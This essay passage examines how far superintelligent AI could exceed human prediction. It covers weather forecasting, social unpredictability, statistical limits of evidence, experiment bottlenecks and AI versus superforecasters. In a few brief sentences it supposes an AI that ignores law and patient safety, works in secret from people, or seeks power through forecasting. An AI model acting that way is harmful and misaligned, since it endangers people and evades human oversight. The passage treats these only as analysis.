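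For most chaotic systems nobody has measured how close people are to the ceiling, but for the weather there are decades of data.

### How far ahead people can forecast the weather

In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported that weather forecasts had improved by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Heninger and Johnson guess that progress has been steady because computing power grew exponentially while the problem became exponentially harder. This fits the horizon formula, since if errors double every two days, each extra day of warning requires a starting error about 30% smaller.

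Until recently, all the best weather forecasts came from programs that solve the equations of physics. Machine-learning models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather instead use about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to learn how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours or the next day. They make longer forecasts by applying what they have learned repeatedly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the world's leading physics-based models, put a machine-learning model into regular service in February 2025 and reported that it was up to 20% better than the physics-based model on some measures.

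*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models now outperform the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common measures, with far less computation. Pangu-Weather's forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns are useful for 9.3 days by the usual standard, which is a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking extremes.

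This success is a reason to doubt confident claims about where the limits of prediction lie. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. It was based on a method that finds a past day almost identical to today and looks at what happened next. Neural networks need only 40 years of records because they generalise from days that are only partly similar. The estimate was correct or nearly correct for the method it was based on, but far too high for forecasting from past data in general.

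Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a physics-based model the differences grew very rapidly at first, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but in the AI model Pangu-Weather they did not. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is because the training data leave out small, fast motions, so the AI models learn the average effect of these motions on the large patterns but not their fast-growing errors. In a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained on complete data showed the rapid growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained only on the slow variables at wide intervals.

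The team found a similar trade-off between versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with one-hour steps shows something like Lorenz's rapid error growth, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with one-day steps. This comparison is harder to interpret because the hourly version needs 24 times as many steps and so has more chances to make errors. Still, it seems that ignoring detail can improve a forecast.

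AI weather models have a weaker record beyond two weeks. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine leading models for a simulated year and found that some became numerically unstable, some drifted away from a realistic climate and some stopped reproducing the seasons. Researchers have made more progress by predicting broader conditions, such as whether a week will be unusually warm, instead of each day's weather. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the weather. It roughly matches ECMWF's physics-based forecasts overall and beats them on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model with similar skill to ECMWF's long-range system, trained on more than 10,000 years of weather generated by another AI model.

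### Testing the two-week limit

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) questioned the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a GraphCast forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have improved the forecast, applied them, and repeated the process many times.

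The adjusted starting states reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%, with an improvement of at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim also adjusted a smaller set of 61 forecasts with higher numerical precision and over a longer period. In these, the forecast pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days by the 0.6 standard. They concluded that some starting states allow forecasts of the real atmosphere far beyond two weeks, and that errors in small-scale motions may have only a weak effect on the large patterns.

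The adjustments required knowing how the weather turned out, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The adjustments may also be overfitted. A starting state contains about 10.8 million adjustable numbers, and changing them all after seeing the outcome might reproduce the outcome without finding the true starting state. Vonich and Hakim replied that the changes were about as large as the usual errors in such estimates, and that on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which is known to be too weak in the standard data. But when they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the squared error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so much of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

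Vonich and Hakim accept that their follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes their 30-day result less certain. They kept the starting state fixed and tuned a small part of GraphCast's network to each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. Correcting the network separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87%. If changing the model works as well as changing the starting state, researchers cannot tell from a good fit after the event which of them was wrong. Vonich and Hakim also say they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

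They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. On a standard measure of pressure patterns, these changes reduced the error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. Without the test, the reductions were 79% and 14%. The improvement shared by both models is a better guide to how much a more accurate starting state would help, though the two models may have some of the same faults.

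### Better models and better measurements

Machine-learning and physics-based models can start from the same estimate of the atmosphere's state, so comparing their forecasts shows how much a better model can improve predictions without new measurements. So far the improvement has been moderate. An AI might improve forecasts more by using existing measurements to estimate the starting state more accurately. Vonich and Hakim tested a simple version of this by adding the average of all their adjustments to every starting state, which reduced the error by only 1–2%.

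Better measurements would probably improve forecasts more. In simulations by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019), reducing the error in the starting state to a tenth of its present size extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other experiments, researchers run a detailed model twice from almost identical states and treat one run as the real weather, so the model is perfect by construction. The two runs stay more alike than two unrelated weather states would be for about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

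If those figures are about right, current forecasts reach between half and two-thirds of the way to the horizon, so people have not reached the limit even in the standard example of a chaotic system. A superintelligence could probably add some days, but it would need more and better instruments to get most of them, and those take time and money to build.

### Songs and posts in parallel worlds

Nobody can rerun a country's history with one small change, so society has no measured λ from which to calculate a prediction horizon. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) came closer than most to such a rerun in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, known as the Music Lab experiment. Their website let more than 14,000 participants listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw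 only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

The first group's choices measured how appealing each song was by itself. In the eight worlds, popular songs became more popular than in the first group, and the popular songs differed from world to world. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th out of 48 in the first group, first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater when the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the download counts harder to miss. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

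So even a forecaster who knew everything about the songs could not have named the winners in advance. A few early downloads, which depended on who happened to arrive first, influenced later visitors. This is a kind of instability, but it isn't chaos in the strict sense. Each world had different visitors, so the experiment did not compare two nearly identical starting states, and nobody showed that small differences grew exponentially. It looks more like the multistable case, in which a system can settle into any of several outcomes. Prediction may get easier with time in such a system, because a song with a large lead tends to keep it. In a chaotic system, by contrast, today's state is less informative the further ahead one tries to predict.

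In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Travis Martin and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how far Twitter posts would spread. They used hundreds of millions of posts and extensive data on what the posts said, who wrote them and how far those people's earlier posts had spread. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could repeat the same post many times. Good predictions were possible if all posts were about equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious they were. Even slight uncertainty about how contagious posts were made the best possible predictions much worse.

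The simulation gives some reason to think that the ceiling for real posts is well below perfect prediction. It does not show where that ceiling is, because that depends on how closely the artificial network resembles Twitter. The result from real posts only shows that the ceiling is at least as high as the best models of 2016 reached. A stronger AI might use information about a post, or about the people likely to see it, that those models did not use.

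Martin and colleagues were also predicting how widely a post would be shared before anyone had shared it. In a 2014 study of photos on Facebook, Justin Cheng and colleagues instead gave a program data on the first five shares and had it predict whether the total would at least double. It was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its predictions improved when it had data on more shares.

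## Problems that need evidence more than thought

Many real-world problems, like the one with the Facebook photos, are hard because there are too few observations. An agent that keeps thinking about the same few observations soon has nothing more to learn from them.

### How slowly evidence accumulates

Suppose someone wants to estimate the average of a noisy quantity, and single measurements typically differ from the true average by σ. If the measurements are independent, the average of n of them has a typical error, called the *standard error*, of

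σ/√n.

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many observations, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. If a coin lands heads on 60% of tosses, it takes about 100 tosses for the surplus of heads to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If it lands heads on 51% of tosses, it takes about 10,000. No analysis of the first hundred tosses of the 51% coin, however clever, could reliably tell it from a fair one.

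Investors usually look for small biases of this sort. The *Sharpe ratio* of an investment strategy is its average yearly return above what cash would earn, divided by the typical variation in that return from year to year. After T years, the average return of a strategy with Sharpe ratio S should be S × √T standard errors above zero. Reaching 2 standard errors therefore takes (2/S)² years, or 16 years for a respectable ratio of 0.5. Luck also affects good strategies, so this one would pass that test only about half the time after 16 years. An 80% chance of passing takes about 32 years. Checking the results every day instead of every year doesn't help, because the error in the average return depends on the length of the record in years.

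A superintelligence that had only the record of one such strategy would have to wait as long as everybody else. It might do better by understanding why the strategy makes money, or by running many strategies at once. Sixteen unrelated strategies that each have a ratio of 0.5 have a combined ratio of 2, and one year of results is enough to tell that from luck. This requires that competitors leave that many good strategies unused.

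### Overfitting and simple rules

When data are scarce, a more powerful method can do worse than a crude one. A flexible model can *overfit* by matching both the lasting pattern in its sample and chance patterns that do not recur in new cases. For example, someone who tests 1,000 worthless investment strategies on past prices will find about 23 that beat zero by two standard errors through luck alone, and a machine that tests a million will find about 23,000.

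Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error a model makes because it is too simple to capture the pattern, and variance is the error it makes because its fit depends on the particular sample. Making a model more flexible usually lowers bias and raises variance, while adding data lowers variance. The best model for 50 observations may therefore be much simpler than the best model for 50,000.

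The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in "Homo Heuristicus" (2009) that this is why people's rules of thumb can be more accurate than complex methods as well as quicker. One of their main examples is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person goes through clues, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is the national capital. The person chooses based on the first clue on which the cities differ and ignores the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a test on 20 real-world problems that compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the clues together. On the data used to fit the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%.

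Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal found a more extreme case in 2009. The textbook way to divide money among assets is to calculate the best balance of risk and return. For 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances, which measure how much the returns vary and how far they move together. The calculation tends to put the most money into whichever assets the investor has overestimated most. The three economists used seven sets of monthly returns to compare 14 versions of this approach with putting an equal share into each asset. None of the 14 was consistently better. They estimated that the basic method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

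These figures apply to one method, and another may need far less data. The AI weather models, for example, worked with 40 years of records. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the optimised portfolios had done badly because their return forecasts came from short samples. They found that optimisation beat equal shares when it used plain long-run estimates. Flexible models also don't always overfit. Many neural networks have more adjustable numbers than training examples and still predict new cases well, for reasons that researchers only partly understand.

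A superintelligence could also use a simple rule whenever that was the best choice, so overfitting is no reason to expect it to do worse than people. A sceptic could more plausibly argue that it might often choose the same simple rule as a sensible human.

### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether clever methods could make up for missing information about people. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe how 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes in the lives of American families. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 children from birth, most of them born to unmarried parents. The teams received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine, and for half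 of the families they also received the outcomes at age 15. They had to predict the outcomes for the rest:

- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- the household's material hardship
- whether the family had suffered an eviction
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training

The organisers used R² to score the final predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen. R² is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark model that used only four pieces of information about each family did almost as well.

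*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, points out that R² is hard to compare between outcomes that differ in how common they are. This problem applies to the scores for the yes-or-no outcomes. In the teams' training data, 6% of families had been evicted, while 21% of caregivers had lost a job and 23% had taken part in job training.

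Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. Teams with quite different methods went wrong about the same families, which suggests that they lacked information more than skill. This is some of the best evidence that people are already near the limit of what can be predicted, though only for this dataset. Even that is uncertain, because about 2,000 families are few to learn from when each comes with 13,000 pieces of information. With more families, the same techniques might have found patterns that nobody could detect among 2,000.

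For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families at length to find out what the data had missed. They trace the errors to several sources. Some important events happened after the child was nine, so nobody could have recorded them in advance. The survey left out other things that mattered, or measured them too crudely. There were also too few families to learn from. Any forecaster would find it hard to allow for events that have not happened yet, but better questions and more families would reduce the other errors.

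*Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study, found unexpectedly useful information in essays that British children born in 1958 had written at age 11. From these essays, language models predicted the children's cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. Ability and schooling are probably easier to predict than an eviction, and children's school careers have changed since the 1960s. Still, the essays had been in an archive for decades before any machine could use them this way.

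### Learning more from each observation

An agent can choose which observations to make instead of averaging whatever ones come along. In the game of twenty questions, a player who always splits the remaining possibilities in half can identify one object among 2²⁰, or about a million. Each further question doubles the number of possibilities the player can handle, whereas under the square-root law, doubling the number of observations reduces the error by less than a third. A scientist who chooses experiments well can sometimes narrow down the possible explanations in a similar way.

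Twenty questions are enough only if the answers are reliable, so clever questions help most where reliable answers are available. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, information theory puts the minimum at about 38 questions. At a 45% chance, the minimum is about 2,800, because as answers get close to coin tosses, the number needed grows with the inverse square of their margin over chance, as in the square-root law. One month's profit or loss is about as unreliable a guide to whether an investment strategy works, since a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 loses money in roughly 44% of months.

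Knowledge from earlier cases also reduces the need for new data. Sotala retells a story from Klein's research about a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered everyone out without knowing quite why, and moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about. He had never been in this house, but he knew how ordinary kitchen fires behave, so a few odd details were enough to alert him.

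Such knowledge can be worth years of data. Suppose an investor knows that the true average annual returns of a certain kind of strategy typically lie within 3 percentage points of a known figure, while a single year's return varies by about 15 points. On standard assumptions, this knowledge is worth as much as (15/3)² = 25 years of results from a new strategy of that kind. An AI that had absorbed most of what people have written would bring a lot of background knowledge to any new problem. However, somebody had to collect the data behind that knowledge, and the knowledge can mislead when the new case is unlike the old ones.

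Existing data may also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have viscous blood. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that hundreds of such connections have yet to be made.

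How much a superintelligent AI could achieve by thought alone depends heavily on how many discoveries people have overlooked in existing data. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay on AI slightly above the human level, leaves open whether a superintelligent AI developer's advantage over a human one would be a factor of three or a factor of a thousand. It would be nearer three if each advance in AI depends on a lot of routine work to gather information, and nearer a thousand if people keep overlooking breakthroughs that the available data would already support. Examples like CRISPR show that people do overlook things, but they are a poor guide to how often, since nobody can count the discoveries still to be made.

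### General relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes perhaps the boldest claim about how much an agent could learn from little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim one at a time, giving Earth one bit of information per second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits. They work out that the bits form a grid, and after years two theories survive: the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and the automaton theory fails within 128 bits. People eventually work out the physics and psychology of the beings who sent the message, talk their way onto those beings' internet, and build tiny self-assembling machines in their world. This takes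 half a billion years for the humans, who think vastly faster than the senders, but only three days for the senders.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that, as in twenty questions, one bit can on average eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he thinks people fall far short of this limit. An ideal reasoner would consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express and give more weight to the simpler ones. That would take infinite computing power, and he would bet that no real agent will ever come close to this ideal.

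The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, answered in 2023 that the apple video doesn't contain the right information. The first few frames would teach an AI a lot, such as that objects exist and move in three dimensions. Later frames quickly become less informative, and the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first twenty. The video also gives no sign that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. An AI that watched the apples fall side by side would see no attraction between them, which would count against Newton's theory.

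An AI that had never heard of the Earth would also find other explanations simpler, such as that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship or that the ground pulls on everything equally. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Henry Cavendish needed 160-kilogram balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. The effects of general relativity are even harder to detect. The early evidence for it was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and a tiny bending of starlight near the sun. titotal also says that the post's pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

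Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the AI's hypotheses, while titotal argues against the stronger claim that the AI would have good reason to believe it. A powerful thinker could probably invent the right theory from very little data, but would need the right kind of data to choose it over its rivals. Even in Yudkowsky's story, years of thought narrow the options to two theories, and about two minutes of new data rule one out. The humans in the story also learn a great deal from the senders' physics papers, which report experiments the senders had already done.

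As titotal concedes, no real AI would have so little evidence. One with internet access could look up general relativity. It would lack evidence only where nobody has made the relevant measurements, and it would then have to make them itself or get people to make them.

### Waiting for experiments

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks what would then hold back progress, by analogy with an air force that gains nothing from more pilots when it is short of planes. He lists five factors:

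- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *The need for data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
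- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and governments slow down change.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

He expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen as AI finds ways round them, for example by designing experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years' worth in one year.

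This guess requires more than faster thinking. If experiments take up half the time of a research project, an AI that thinks infinitely fast can at most double the project's speed. To make the project ten times as fast, the AI must also reduce the time spent on experiments, by doing fewer of them or by running many at once. Amodei thinks both are possible. He argues that most major discoveries in biology did not depend on one another, and that the same few researchers often made several of them, which suggests skill more than lengthy trial and error. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because successful researchers also attract money, equipment and gifted students.

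Clinical trials show how better ideas can reduce the need for data. In a standard trial that compares a drug with a placebo, each group needs roughly 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the typical variation between patients. A drug with a small effect (d = 0.2) needs about 400 patients per group, while one with a large effect (d = 0.8) needs about 25. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

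Even a highly effective drug can have rare side effects. If one patient in 1,000 suffers a particular harm, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Some effects also appear slowly, so a drug against ageing might need decades of testing unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. An AI that did not care about people could ignore the law and the patients' safety, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow. If it worked in secret, each experiment would give people another chance to notice.

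So far, AI seems to have shortened the work that comes before clinical trials more than the trials themselves. Insilico Medicine, a drug company that uses AI to choose its targets and design its molecules, says it took about 18 months to go from a new target for a lung disease to a drug candidate, a step that usually takes several years. The drug, rentosertib, then went through ordinary human trials. In a trial published in 2025, about six years after the project began, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres with the placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to establish whether the drug works.

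In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the clinical trial results of drugs discovered with the help of AI across the industry. Between 80% and 90% had succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, compared with about 40–65% of drugs in general. About 40% had succeeded in phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works. That was similar to the rate for other drugs, though the phase 2 sample was very small. If the pattern holds, AI has become good at designing molecules with suitable properties but not yet at predicting which ones will cure a disease, which depends on biology that nobody has fully measured.

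A simulation can show how well AI chooses and interprets experiments when they take almost no time to run. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, describes such a test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). ARIA's researchers built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those of real science, and gave language models three to six simulated instruments to investigate each one. The models proposed hypotheses, chose experiments, ran them and revised their theories for up to 24 hours.

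In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics world. The scoring was generous because ARIA counted each model's best run out of three and did not penalise false rules. But scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

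The models could have discovered the rules they missed, and the instruments returned results immediately, so in these worlds the models were limited by skill rather than data. Stronger models will probably find more of these rules. ARIA did not report how human scientists would do with the same instruments, so the test does not measure how far AI could surpass people at choosing experiments. In a real laboratory, the models would also have had to wait for each result.

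## Forecasting world events

Forecasting competitions can test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has little room to outdo trained humans, because entrants give probabilities for many future events, which can then be compared with what happens. AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters in 2026, so the next few years should show whether people were already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

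### The Brier score

The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, and a perfect forecaster would average 0. (Some older papers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

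Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and nothing known beforehand tells the ones that will happen from the ones that won't. A forecaster who gives each of them a probability p can expect an average score of

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

For events that each have a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 70%, which gives an average squared error of 0.21. No forecaster can do better on average, so 0.21 is the irreducible uncertainty. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22, and one who is certain that every event will happen averages 0.30. In general, if events have a true probability q, the minimum average error is q(1 − q), and a forecast of p adds (p − q)².

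Better information lowers the minimum score. If half of these events really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, a forecaster who can tell which is which averages (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17.

A score alone doesn't show how close a forecaster is to the minimum. Someone who averages 0.21 may be correctly giving 70% to events that had a 70% chance of happening, or giving only 54% to events that were certain to happen.

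### Superforecasters

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. This could easily have been a sign that no forecaster could do much better.

Tetlock's next project showed that some people could do much better. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which teams forecast several hundred world events, mostly a few months ahead. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of them *superforecasters*. About 70% of superforecasters kept that rank the following year, so luck does not explain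 most of their success.

As evidence of room for improvement in forecasting, Sotala cites this work's finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. A 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues reports a larger gap on a different measure. Superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably at 300 days as regular forecasters could at 60, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

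Everyone in the tournament could read the same news, so the superforecasters' advantage came from skill, effort and working in good teams. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well below the limit of possible accuracy, though the superforecasters may have been close to it.

In a 2021 analysis, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and selection had improved the tournament's forecasts mainly by reducing noise, meaning random scatter in people's judgements. Averaging many forecasts also removes noise, so little is left in the average forecast of a group of superforecasters. This suggests that an AI would have to get more information out of the evidence to beat such a group by a wide margin.

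### AI on ForecastBench

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask it about events that have already happened, but then the answers can leak. The model may have seen them in training, or its search tool may find an article written after the event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and corrects for language models' usual biases. The paper reports that the system matched superforecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, notes that this result came from two rounds of questions whose answers were already known. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, and 1.65% of the search results contained leaks. Even that small share could matter, because the scores differed by only 0.003.

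ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), avoids the problem by using only questions about events that have not yet happened. It has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to regularly updated records, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and *prediction markets*, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Market questions are often about one-off events, which have no long record to look up.

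In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every language model on a sample of 200 questions. About a year later, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

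AI parity with superforecasters came slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In April, superforecasters had still led the closest AI system on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

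Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses "a frozen human baseline from a single 2024 engagement". No superforecaster answered the 2026 questions, so FRI has to estimate how well they would have done. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but FRI accepts that the estimate gets less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

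Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked how many of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had improved on the price. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their near-tie may therefore show mainly that both stayed close to the market.

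### AI against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and bots more directly by having ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same new questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March.

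Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. The head-to-head score is roughly 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which means the professionals typically gave the outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%.

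Metaculus reports that the bots scored −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it tended to be by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the sample for each type was small.

In the newest result, from December, the bots scored −0.26 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference between the bots and the professionals is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't establish a tie, because a gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points. The true gap could plausibly be 6 points in either direction. Individually, the professionals are still stronger, taking the top four places and six of the top ten.

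AI has also started to win open competitions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people came first and second and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the next cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang in Texas built the winning bot, and he estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, Hindustan Times reports. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This might mean that easy improvements are still available, or that luck decides the order among systems of about equal skill. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The current cup runs until 1 January 2027,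 according to Metaculus (2026).

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes forecasting bots' success mostly to the amount of research they can do. An AI can do work in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He thinks such systems can still improve a lot, partly because they still have mundane faults, such as failing to load some web pages. His explanation of their success fits Simon's account of bounded rationality, since people skip this research because of the effort it takes.

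### What the tournaments leave out

Nearly all of these questions resolve within a few months. An agent that wanted power would also need to know what would happen under each action it could take. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, discusses how far AI's forecasting success extends to such questions.

A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. FRI tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts the blog's author consulted thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

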